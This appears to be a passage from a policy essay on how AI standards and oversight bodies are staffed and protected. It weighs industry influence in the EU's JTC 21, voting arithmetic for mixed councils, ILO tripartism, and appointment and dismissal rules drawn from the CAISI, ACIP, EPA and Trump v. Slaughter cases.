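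In March 2025 the committee's inclusiveness task group sent round a questionnaire. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Only weeks earlier the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". The Commission gave no response rate for the questionnaire, and the full results are on a members-only platform.

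The two counts may be closer than they look. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independents, industry's share would drop from 55 percent to 38 percent. Whether the committee looks balanced therefore depends on how consultants are classified, and consultants at JTC 21 do not have to say publicly who pays them.

The national figures matter more because the national committees hold the votes. Civil society is scarcer in the French and British committees than among the experts that the LinkedIn search found at European level. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, not a personal one, but can affect how firmly it comes across.

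Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and to apply the rules that govern its own expert groups, under which members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that applying those rules would bar every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of the expertise it needs. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

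### Why equal access produces unequal influence

Money is the most obvious reason. Organisations usually pay a membership fee to the national standards body to join a national delegation, and experts generally cover their own travel. A company with offices in several EU countries can join the standards body in each of them. A former representative of the consumer organisation BEUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. An anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, then learning that they all had the same line manager. These accounts don't show how often this happens, but Roberts and Ziosi heard the same complaint about ISO and the IEC.

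Time matters at least as much. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing organisations. They chose the sample for its variety, so the interviews don't show how common each view is. One interviewee said large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. In *Bias baked in*, a non-profit expert says it took nine months just to get access to documents.

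Few people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people really follow it and at most five write the text. If that is typical, a committee's membership list is a poor guide to who shapes its standards, because one diligent company can supply several of the writers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported similar obstacles in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), while the AI Act was still a proposal. It interviewed JTC 21 experts and held workshops and polls with civil society groups. Most of the experts saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes, the obscurity of the process and the dominance of industry. Few workshop participants felt they knew enough about AI and standards to contribute. The institute warned that it had spoken to few people, partly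 because JTC 21 does not publish its experts' names.

It also argued that more seats would probably not be enough. The AI Act requires, for instance, that the remaining risk from a high-risk system be acceptable, and deciding how much risk to people's rights is acceptable is a political question. Adding campaigners would bring more views to an engineering committee but would not give it the authority to answer that question.

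Skill matters most at the start, when someone has to write the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in AI standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less compliance will cost the company.

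JTC 21 often starts from an existing text. More than a third of the standards it had in preparation closely resembled existing ISO and IEC standards. Seven of those international standards had a listed editor, and six of the seven were edited by corporate representatives. Civil society associations with a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend at ISO and the IEC, so they may first see a text after its main choices have been made.

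Wider participation can also slow the work. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that people who could attend only now and then were replaced by newcomers, who reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. ISO standards already take between 18 months and three years. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI developers as largely absent despite their resources, because these companies had no tradition of standards work and preferred faster organisations.

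The European Commission proposes to strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The same proposal would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The two aims conflict unless the Commission can make it much easier for outsiders to take part. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to consider the proposal.

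Well-resourced participants do not always win. When JTC 21 began work on quality management, large US companies pushed hard for it to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the committee that wrote the standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The dispute delayed the work for more than a year, until JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what suited the act and departing from it elsewhere.

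The Commission reached the same view. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the act's requirements, in part because the standard addresses risk to the organisation, whereas the act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the Commission had cited a separate European standard on quality management, EN 18286, the first to gain legal effect under the AI Act. Consensus let the objectors slow the process, but they also had the support of a government body that could refuse the finished text.

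## The argument that equal seats protect a body's autonomy

The European Commission can refuse a finished standard. This power helped the experts who resisted ISO/IEC 42001, but it could also block a text that experts wanted and officials disliked. Supporters of equal seats hope to keep both companies and officials from dominating, since neither can outvote everyone else with a third of the seats.

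In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of American executives and officials settle high-stakes questions about AI in private meetings, and wants governance that is "representative, transparent, and accountable". Equal seats can make a body more representative, but showing that they also keep it independent of government takes further argument.

### Five premises

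At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each group's members speak for that group. Civil society members, for instance, put the views of civil society and not those of the minister who chose them.
2. No group can win alone, so each group checks the others.
3. The body itself chooses which questions it decides.
4. Nobody can starve the body of money, bypass it or dissolve it because of its decisions.
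5. The body's conclusions become public.

If all five are true, no single group, including the government, controls the body. A government that wanted a particular finding would have to persuade people who do not depend on it, on a question it did not pick. It would have no way to threaten them, and the public could read the result.

Equal seats establish only the argument's premise, that no group can win a vote alone. A national AI testing council might have three members each from developers, civil society and government, with no other safeguards in its founding law. The minister could pick civil society members who already agree with the ministry, ask the council to examine only last year's models, renew its grant a month at a time and shelve its reports. Each group would still have three seats, but the government would rarely lose a vote that mattered, because the minister would have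 chosen the civil society members and what the council examined.

Closing these gaps takes other rules that let the groups nominate their own members, give the body a right to open inquiries, secure its funding under a law that ministers cannot change alone, and require it to publish. Existing AI bodies lack several of these rules. For example, the Commission chooses the EU forum's members, and CAISI has left test reports unpublished.

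### Nine seats and five votes

Even the premise that no group can win alone depends on who fills the seats. Suppose a decision needs five of the council's nine votes, the government's three members vote together, and each of the other six members independently has a 20% chance of agreeing with them. The government then needs two of those six votes to win.

The chance that none of them agrees is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The chance that exactly one agrees is 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.39. The government wins in all other cases, about 34 percent of the time. Equal seats are therefore a real obstacle for the government, which loses about two votes in three.

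If the government fills one civil society seat with an ally, it needs only one vote from the remaining five members and wins 67 percent of the time. With two allies it always wins. One remedy is to require six votes instead of five, which cuts the government's chance of winning without allies to about 10 percent. It would then need three allies to guarantee a win.

| Allies in civil society seats | Government wins when five votes are needed | Government wins when six votes are needed | Government can block others' proposals when six votes are needed |
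|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 10% | 74% |
| 1 | 67% | 26% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the drawback of a higher threshold. Suppose the government wants to stop the other members from publishing a critical report. If publication takes six votes, all six outsiders must support it, which has a 26 percent chance of happening, and a single ally among them lets the government block every such report. With a simple majority and no allies, the government could block only 34 percent of them. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder for a government to push something through the council but easier for it to block a report.

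The figures also depend on how much the groups disagree and whether their members vote together. If each outsider agrees with the government with probability 0.4, the government wins 77 percent of simple-majority votes without placing any allies. If developers and civil society each vote as a bloc, and each bloc sides with the government with probability 0.2, the government wins 36 percent of the time whether the threshold is five or six, because either bloc gives it three more votes. A ministry and an AI industry that both want light regulation would together hold six of the nine seats.

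### What members can do besides vote

Defenders of mixed membership can fairly reply that this arithmetic misses most of the value of having outsiders on a body. Many of these bodies only give advice, which a government can ignore without winning a vote. On this view, outsiders make interference politically riskier. A minister can overrule a team of civil servants without anyone hearing of it, but overruling a council that includes large companies and well-known charities offends organisations with their own lawyers, press officers and allies in parliament.

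Members also see things that outsiders don't, such as which questions were dropped from the agenda and how drafts changed. When they complain, journalists and legislators have reason to treat them as witnesses. Pressure is also harder to hide, because the government has to apply it to people it doesn't employ.

These are good reasons to include outsiders, but they hold only if members receive the papers, may speak about them and can reach someone with the power to act. NIST's clearance rule for consortium members' opinion articles shows that members cannot always speak freely.

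In the 1980s, American political scientists developed a theory that legislators, who cannot watch everything an agency does, write laws that give interest groups a place in its procedures so that the groups can raise the alarm when the agency strays. In this theory, the groups constrain the agency on behalf of the legislature, which can rewrite the agency's law. A council that can complain only to the minister it is complaining about is in a much weaker position. To constrain the minister, it would need an interested parliament or a court.

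Research on why officials appoint outsiders supports the same conclusion. Doherty (2013), a working paper on committees that US agencies created or renewed between 2001 and 2011, argues that agency heads in technical fields set up expert committees as a cheaper way to acquire expertise. The rival explanation is that they use committees to control agency staff whose politics differ from their own. Under either explanation, the committee serves the person who set it up. That can be healthy, since an agency head who wants expertise has a motive to choose competent people and listen to them, but the motive weakens when their advice becomes embarrassing.

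In *Contractual Politics and the Institutionalization of Bureaucratic Influence*, Parker and Parker use data on US advisory committees to argue that groups and political parties make implicit contracts that give the groups a regular channel of influence. If they are right, a group with a seat could lose that channel by protesting.

### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, is a much older test of the argument. Governments, employers and workers have shared its seats in fixed proportions since 1919. *A Challenging Ménage à Trois* (La Hovary, 2015) explains that the ILO's founders wanted a credible alternative to Bolshevism at a time of strikes across Europe, and that a purely consultative role for workers would not have provided one.

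The ILO gives governments, employers and workers fixed but unequal shares of seats. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual Conference, which adopts the standards. The Governing Body, which runs the organisation between conferences, has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. According to La Hovary, the 2:1:1 ratio exists so that employers or workers cannot outvote governments. In the Governing Body's committees, however, the three groups have equal votes.

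Delegates vote individually, so a country's workers' delegate may vote against its government. Government delegates would still dominate if they all voted together, but they represent states with different interests. A national AI council lacks this protection because all its government members answer to the same cabinet.

In other respects the ILO comes closer to meeting the five premises than most AI bodies do. Employers' and workers' delegates elect their own members of the Governing Body, which sets the Conference's agenda and appoints the Director-General. The non-government votes also have some influence. In November 2026 the Governing Body gave Gilbert Houngbo of Togo a second term as Director-General after his rival, Spain's labour minister Yolanda Díaz, withdrew. She withdrew when a key union endorsed him, according to Reuters' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term*.

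### Who speaks for the workers

At the Conference, though, each government nominates its country's employers' and workers' delegates. The constitution obliges it to choose them in agreement with the most representative organisations of employers and workers, "if such organizations exist". In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice considered a Dutch workers' delegate whom several smaller union federations supported and the largest one opposed. The court accepted him because the smaller federations together had more members than the largest one. La Hovary notes that the opinion still guides the ILO's Credentials Committee, which has members from all three groups and examines objections to delegates.

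The committee can propose that the Conference reject a delegate, but rejection takes two thirds of the votes cast. In 1923 a French delegate protested that Italy's workers' delegate came from a fascist organisation that included both workers and employers. The Conference accepted the Italian delegate by 63 votes to 17, according to the New Zealand Times' *Labour Conference* (1923).

La Hovary writes that by 2015 the Conference had invalidated only the nominations of Myanmar's workers' delegate. This may be a slight undercount, since *What is the substance of tripartism in the international labour organisation* (1977) records that in 1963 the Conference overrode its committee and adopted a minority proposal on South Africa. A milder outcome is a reprimand, as in 2025, when the Conference told India to follow the nomination rule in future, according to *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*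 in People's Democracy, an Indian party weekly hostile to the government.

The words "if such organizations exist" also give governments a loophole. If a state has only one union federation and controls it, disqualifying the federation leaves no organisation to consult, and the government may choose whom it likes. *What is the substance of tripartism* lists the Soviet Union in 1937 and Franco's Spain in 1956 as cases where this reasoning was used. In 1950 the committee considered Venezuela, whose government had dissolved the most representative unions and then picked its workers' delegate from local ones.

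Belarus is a current example. A government-aligned federation fills its workers' seats, and the country's independent union leaders are in prison or exile. Salidarnast's *Prisons, the FPB and the sham ‘social dialogue’* reports that Belarus's deputy labour minister, the head of the federation and the employers' representative all made the same case at a special ILO hearing in June 2026. This account comes from exiled Belarusian trade unionists, who are parties to the dispute. But the European Union shares their concern about the delegation, and its *ILC114* statement urged Belarus to agree its nominees with genuine, independent organisations.

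Unseating a false workers' delegate would not give Belarusian workers a vote. When the Conference refuses a workers' delegate, the same country's employers' delegate may speak but not vote, while the two government delegates keep their votes. The Belarusian government would lose a friendly delegate's vote, but its own two votes would be the only ones the country had left.

Employers' seats raise the same problem. From 1954 the Conference argued bitterly over "employers" from countries where the state owned the enterprises. In *Soviet Employers in the ILO*, Windmuller considered the dispute almost without parallel in the organisation's history. When the Conference debated giving such delegates from seven Communist countries places on its committees, the chief US employers' delegate, William McGrath, threatened to call for a boycott, according to *Communists in I.L.O*, a newspaper report of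 the time. The Conference then voted to give them the places.

Where employers and workers do speak for themselves, they check each other effectively and sometimes stop the work. In 2012 a long-running disagreement over whether a 1948 convention protects the right to strike became an institutional crisis. The stalemate lasted more than a decade, until the International Court of Justice sided with the workers, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The American Dream, on a Watchlist*. A national AI council in a similar deadlock might have only the government to resolve it.

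### Withheld dues and withdrawal

Member states pay for the ILO, and the 2:1:1 ratio does not fully apply to financial decisions. The Conference decides the financial arrangements, but the constitution requires the budget to be approved by a committee made up only of government representatives.

The United States normally pays 22 percent of that budget. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to cancel its contribution. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the White House said the ILO "works to unionise foreign workers and punish U.S. corporate interests abroad". The White House was therefore objecting to the organisation's work as well as its cost.

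By the end of May 2026 the United States owed the ILO 257 million Swiss francs, about $328 million, according to Reuters' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (2026). In November Houngbo said that it had paid nothing for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The US debt was about 70 percent of all unpaid dues, according to El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026). BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025) reported that the ILO had shed about 225 jobs by October 2025. Its management has since approved cutting another 120 posts, and the staff union fears the number could reach 600 by the end of 2027.

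The ILO has some ways to penalize a member state that does not pay its dues. In April 2026 it appointed a US official, Sheng Li, as deputy head, a post that usually goes to an American because the United States is the largest contributor. In June it rescinded the appointment over unpaid US dues, and by mid-November the post was still vacant. Under the ILO constitution, a state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote unless the Conference excuses it, but it keeps its membership. Houngbo said in November that the United States was still taking part in the Governing Body.

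The shortage also did not stop the Conference from making decisions. In June 2026 it adopted the first binding international standard for people who work through digital platforms, according to *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), by the global union federation IndustriALL. The ILO could carry on because the other members' dues cover most of its budget. An AI body that depends on one government for all its money would have no other income to rely on.

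American employers did protest, as defenders of mixed membership would expect. The American Apparel & Footwear Association wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and congressional leaders in December 2025. In September 2026, ten organisations, most of them trade associations, sent Rubio a letter headed *Immediately Restore, & Continue, U.S. Funding*. One signatory was the US Council for International Business, which the Heritage Foundation's *International Labor Organization* calls the most representative American employers' body in ILO matters. The signatories knew the ILO's work in detail and argued that it served the administration's own aims, such as combating forced labour. More than two months later, the United States had still not paid.

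A state can also leave, but it must give two years' notice, and its withdrawal takes effect only if it has paid what it owes. South Africa left shortly before the 1964 Conference, after other members had begun trying to force it out, and the United States was outside the organisation from 1977 to 1980. A country's employers and workers cannot stay without their government. The ten organisations warned Rubio that American business would lose its votes at the Conference if the United States withdrew.

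## Who appoints and who can dismiss

The ILO's constitution requires a government to agree its choice of workers' delegate with the main unions, but AI bodies rarely give stakeholder groups that much say over their own seats. The European Commission picked most members of the EU's advisory forum from the applicants, and the US administration can hire and dismiss the head of CAISI without anyone else's consent. A government with these powers seldom needs to give orders, because it can choose people who already share its views, and people it can dismiss have a reason not to displease it.

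### Nomination and selection

Whoever draws up the list of candidates may have more influence over who is appointed than whoever makes the final choice. When the UN set up its scientific panel, the Secretary-General sent the General Assembly 40 names for 40 seats, so he had largely settled the membership before any government voted. If he had sent 80 names, the governments would have made much of the choice.

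A national AI council could let developers and civil society groups nominate their own members and leave the minister to appoint them. If the minister receives one name for each seat, he or she can only accept or refuse it, but with three names the minister can choose the mildest critic. Somebody also has to decide which organisations may nominate, and AI campaign groups have no equivalent of the trade union federations that can claim to speak for most organised workers. If the ministry decides, it regains much of the power it gave up.

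### CAISI's directors

No statute protects the director of CAISI, and three people held the job between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on 23 April, before Burns had finished joining the Commerce Department, an official there thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen someone else.

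The Washington Post gave a different account, citing anonymous sources. According to the extract in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. MeriTalk, which also relays the Post's report, adds that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. The Commerce official whom Mitchell quotes did not give this reason.

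An administration could reasonably worry about a director overseeing tests of his recent employer's models, but Burns could have kept the job and left those tests to a deputy. The reports mention no objection to his time at OpenAI, another company whose models CAISI tests, which suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic mattered more than the general problem of hiring from industry. If the Post is right, Commerce chose the director and the White House removed him, so a director may need to please an office other than the one that formally makes the appointment.

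Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In its April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, the department called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a temporary post. The two statements could both be true, because a department has little reason to announce that an appointment will be short, but outsiders cannot check the official's claim. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration did not disclose why Fall left.

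Raman, who had taken over NIST only on 30 June, then also became CAISI's acting director. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

An acting head fills a post until the government makes a permanent appointment. This keeps an office running, and in Raman's case it put a former dean of engineering in charge. But an acting head has no fixed term, and a government can replace one without the embarrassment of a dismissal. Raman also runs all of NIST. In the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November, two former officials said anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. A permanent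 director with a secure term could more easily have refused this arrangement, or accepted it on published conditions.

Acting heads are common elsewhere in American science. According to Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*, 16 of the 27 institutes and centres at the National Institutes of Health lacked a permanent director, and 14 of those vacancies arose after Trump returned to office.

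### Staggered terms and the vaccine committee

Committee members usually serve fixed terms. If the terms are staggered, meaning they end in different years, a new government inherits most of the members and replaces them gradually.

In the earlier example of a nine-seat AI council, the government needs only two allies among the six outsiders to win every simple-majority vote. Suppose the minister fills each vacancy with an ally. If outsiders serve three-year terms and two end every year, the minister controls the council within a year. With six-year terms, one ending each year, it takes two years. With twelve-year terms, one ending every second year, it takes four, which is as long as many governments last. Staggering terms therefore does little more than slow a determined government down, unless the groups choose their own replacements.

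Fixed terms do little to protect a body's independence if the government can dismiss members before those terms end. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and most private health plans must cover what it recommends at no cost to patients. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr dismissed all 17 members. In a newspaper article that day, he argued that the new administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028 (quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *RFK Jr. Removes All 17 Members of Vaccine Advisory Committee*).

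Kennedy had a point about the timing. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, according to ABC7 New York's *RFK Jr. says he is removing all 17 members*. If the committee's four-year terms had ended evenly, at about four a year, a government that took office in January 2025 would have filled a majority of seats by early 2027. The late appointments delayed that by most of a year or more. A law limiting how many seats any government could fill in one year would have prevented the problem. Kennedy instead removed every member and named the first replacements two days later.

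### The court case over the new members

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, relying on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to be fairly balanced. Judge Murphy (2026) concluded in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* on 16 March that they would probably win.

Murphy began with the committee's charter, which calls for people with expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He found that at most six of the committee's 15 current members had any meaningful experience of vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a professor of operations management. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but held that a committee of people without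 vaccine expertise could not represent the range of opinion among vaccine experts.

He also compared how the department had chosen them with its usual practice. Appointments had usually taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's department had taken less than four months, even on the most generous view, and had not explained why it departed from its procedures. Those procedures were fragile. Federal regulations had required each committee to have a written plan for achieving balance, but the government removed that requirement in December 2025.

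The ruling is preliminary, and its protection is limited. Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 new members and all the new committee's votes, but he did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. He also refused to forbid the committee to meet, because striking a balance was in the first instance the agency's "job and prerogative". Kennedy therefore remained free to appoint another committee. Because Murphy had decided the case on the question of balance, he did not rule on the separate claim that Kennedy had unduly influenced the members.

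The government appealed against the suspension of the appointments but not the suspension of the votes. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said the department could not rebuild the committee while a court might block each new appointee, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The appeal judges seemed uneasy about suspending the appointments. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm Murphy had meant the suspension to prevent.

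*The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, gives a fuller account of the hearing. Robert Malone is one of the 13 suspended members, so he has a stake in the outcome, but the questions he reports are serious. Another judge asked whether the paediatricians would still have been injured if the new committee had made exactly the recommendation they wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. Barron pointed out that the law Murphy used lets a court postpone an agency's action, and that these appointments had already taken effect. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, listed no appeal decision in late October.

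The question of who suffers harm matters even more for AI bodies. A vaccine committee's vote can decide whether a patient pays for a vaccine, but a campaign group that objected to the members of a purely advisory AI panel would find it harder to show a court any injury.

### Seats left empty

The vaccine case also left the committee unable to work. It cancelled two meetings after the March ruling, and Kennedy had still not seated replacements in the autumn, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Regulators approved Moderna's new mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but insurers do not have to cover it because no lawful committee has voted on it.

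A court emptied the seats in that case, but a government can also do so deliberately. In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, a large public funder of research. The dismissals left the agency with no board, director or deputy director, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026).

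Many bodies have a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present for a valid decision. A quorum stops two or three loyalists from voting in the name of a depleted committee, but it also lets an appointing authority silence the committee by leaving seats vacant. A government may want to silence a body that publishes warnings about AI models, so a rule that sitting members stay until their successors take office would protect such a body better than a high quorum.

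### Conflict-of-interest rules as a filter

In *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025), Kennedy gave avoiding conflicts of interest as his main reason for the dismissals. His official statement identified no conflicts among the sitting members, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*. He also removed medical organisations from the committee's working groups, where their representatives had helped review clinical evidence, on the ground that the organisations were special interest groups.

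Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop members from voting on recommendations they stand to gain from, but whoever writes the rules decides which ties count as conflicts. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its advisory committees, arguing that the grants compromised their independence. University researchers had to give up either the grant or the seat. Pruitt exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received grants, and imposed no matching ban on people paid by regulated companies.

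Pruitt drew more of the new members from industry, consultancies and state governments. Tony Cox, a risk consultant who had done work for the oil industry, became chair of the clean air committee. Michael Honeycutt, the head toxicologist of Texas's environmental regulator, became chair of the EPA's Science Advisory Board.

Three federal courts ruled against the EPA in 2020. In February a court in New York found that the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for changing its practice, and it later struck down the ban on grant holders. In March the federal appeals court in Boston revived a suit by the Union of Concerned Scientists and held that judges may review whether a committee is fairly balanced. In April the appeals court in Washington found the ban arbitrary because the EPA had not explained why it departed from government-wide ethics rules that let grant holders serve. The ban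 had shaped the committees for more than two years when the agency dropped it that summer. Murphy relied on the Boston decision in the vaccine case.

In both cases the government lost largely because it had not explained itself. A better-prepared minister might do much the same thing lawfully.

EPA head Michael Regan dismissed all the members of the agency's clean air committee and Science Advisory Board in 2021 and appointed new ones. Some of the dismissed members sued, and a federal court rejected their claims, according to Malone and Malone's *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, which cites the episode in defence of Kennedy. The Trump administration removed the Biden-era members in 2025. Malone and Malone are right that dismissing whole committees has precedents under both parties. The EPA's record also suggests that each mass dismissal makes the next more likely, because a new government has little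 reason to keep advisers whom its predecessor appointed after dismissing the previous ones.

Pruitt's choice would be harder for an AI council, because few experts on advanced models are free of financial ties. A rule against recent pay from AI developers would exclude many of the people who know how the models work, which is why the European Commission resisted such a rule for JTC 21. A rule against government research grants would exclude many academics while still allowing developers' staff to serve. The fairest rule would treat both kinds of money alike. It would require members to declare their ties publicly and stand aside from particular decisions, and would ban only people with a direct stake in most of the council's work.

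### Removal for cause in American law

The government can dismiss an official who serves at will for any reason or none. If an official is removable only for cause, the government needs a reason that the law recognises. US statutes usually list these reasons as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

For about 90 years, the main authority for this protection from dismissal was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from such dismissals, because their work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the president's own officials. Congress set up many other commissions on this understanding.

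From 2010 the Supreme Court narrowed *Humphrey's Executor*, and President Trump tested what remained of the precedent by dismissing dozens of protected officials after he returned to office. One was Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three and overruled the precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises this power when it issues binding rules, judges cases and sues companies.

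The Court declined to define the limits of executive power. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the Fed's protection because of its distinct history. Few other agencies have a similar history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) instead describes the decision as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook answer the charge against her.

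How this applies to a new AI body depends on its powers. If Congress created a commission that could license AI models or fine their developers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, whatever the statute said. A center that only tests models and publishes results has a better, though uncertain, case for protection from dismissal, because it does not enforce anything against private companies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Fed.

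The head of such a center would probably count as an "inferior officer", an official whose superior reports to the president. Older decisions allowed Congress to protect some of these officers from dismissal. The Court did not address these protections in Slaughter's case, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the open questions would bring chaos to the lower courts.

Attaching the body to Congress may be safer. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist" them on the president. An AI testing office that reported to Congress could brief legislators and publish its findings, but it could not order a company to do anything. Under American law now, the more power a body has over AI companies, the less Congress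 can do to protect its members from dismissal by the president. Parliaments in countries with other constitutions can still set strong limits on dismissal.

### An elected government's right to choose its advisers

The Court's decision rests on a democratic argument that applies well beyond the United States. In a passage that Texas Standard quotes, Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. Voters can remove a government whose AI policy fails, but not a panel of experts. A newly elected government may also fairly object to advisers whom its defeated rival chose in its last year in office.

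A minister who distrusts an advisory panel can ignore it. In January 2026, Kennedy's department cut the list of routine childhood vaccines without consulting even the committee he had filled with his own appointees. A rule that forces unwelcome advisers on a government may therefore produce an independent panel with no influence.

The argument from elections is strongest for people who advise a minister in private. It is weaker when a panel's votes have legal effects, since Congress is also elected and wrote the balance rule into law. It is weakest for a body that tests AI models and publishes its findings. Voters need information that the government has not filtered to hold it to account for its AI policy, so the same argument supports protecting the people who produce that information. A government could choose its own advisers as it likes without interfering with the testers.

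### Choosing among the safeguards

Nomination by stakeholder groups does most to stop a government from packing a body with allies, because it applies to every vacancy and doesn't depend on a court. It fails when the government controls the groups or decides which of them may nominate. It also gives developers a reliable way to put their own people on the body, so it is better suited to a council that weighs competing interests than to a laboratory that tests the developers' products.

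Allowing removal only for cause gives members limited protection from a government that wants them gone. The government can still decline to reappoint them, as some European governments did with their regulators. It can also allege a cause, as Trump did against Cook. The law then has to settle who judges the allegation and whether the official may respond before being removed. A right to a hearing, written reasons and a ruling by a court or parliamentary committee may protect members as much as the list of permitted causes does. Long, non-renewable terms would remove the pressure to please the minister in order to be reappointed.

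American legislators who can't rely on removal for cause have other ways to protect a body's independence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate consent to appointments, a quorum, or a supermajority for decisions, which would give the minority a veto in a body split between the parties. But the Senate could block a body's work by refusing to confirm anyone, and a supermajority rule could help a government suppress critical reports, as in the nine-seat council.

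Automatic succession, a rule that names in advance who takes over when a head leaves, would have made the most difference at CAISI. If a career deputy had taken over when Burns and Fall left, the administration could still have removed both men but would have gained less by doing so. A deputy might stay for years if the government never chose a successor, but a time limit would reduce that risk, which is smaller than the danger of an empty post. If Congress made CAISI permanent by law, as Representative Obernolte wants, one sentence in the bill could name the deputy as successor.

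## Who pays

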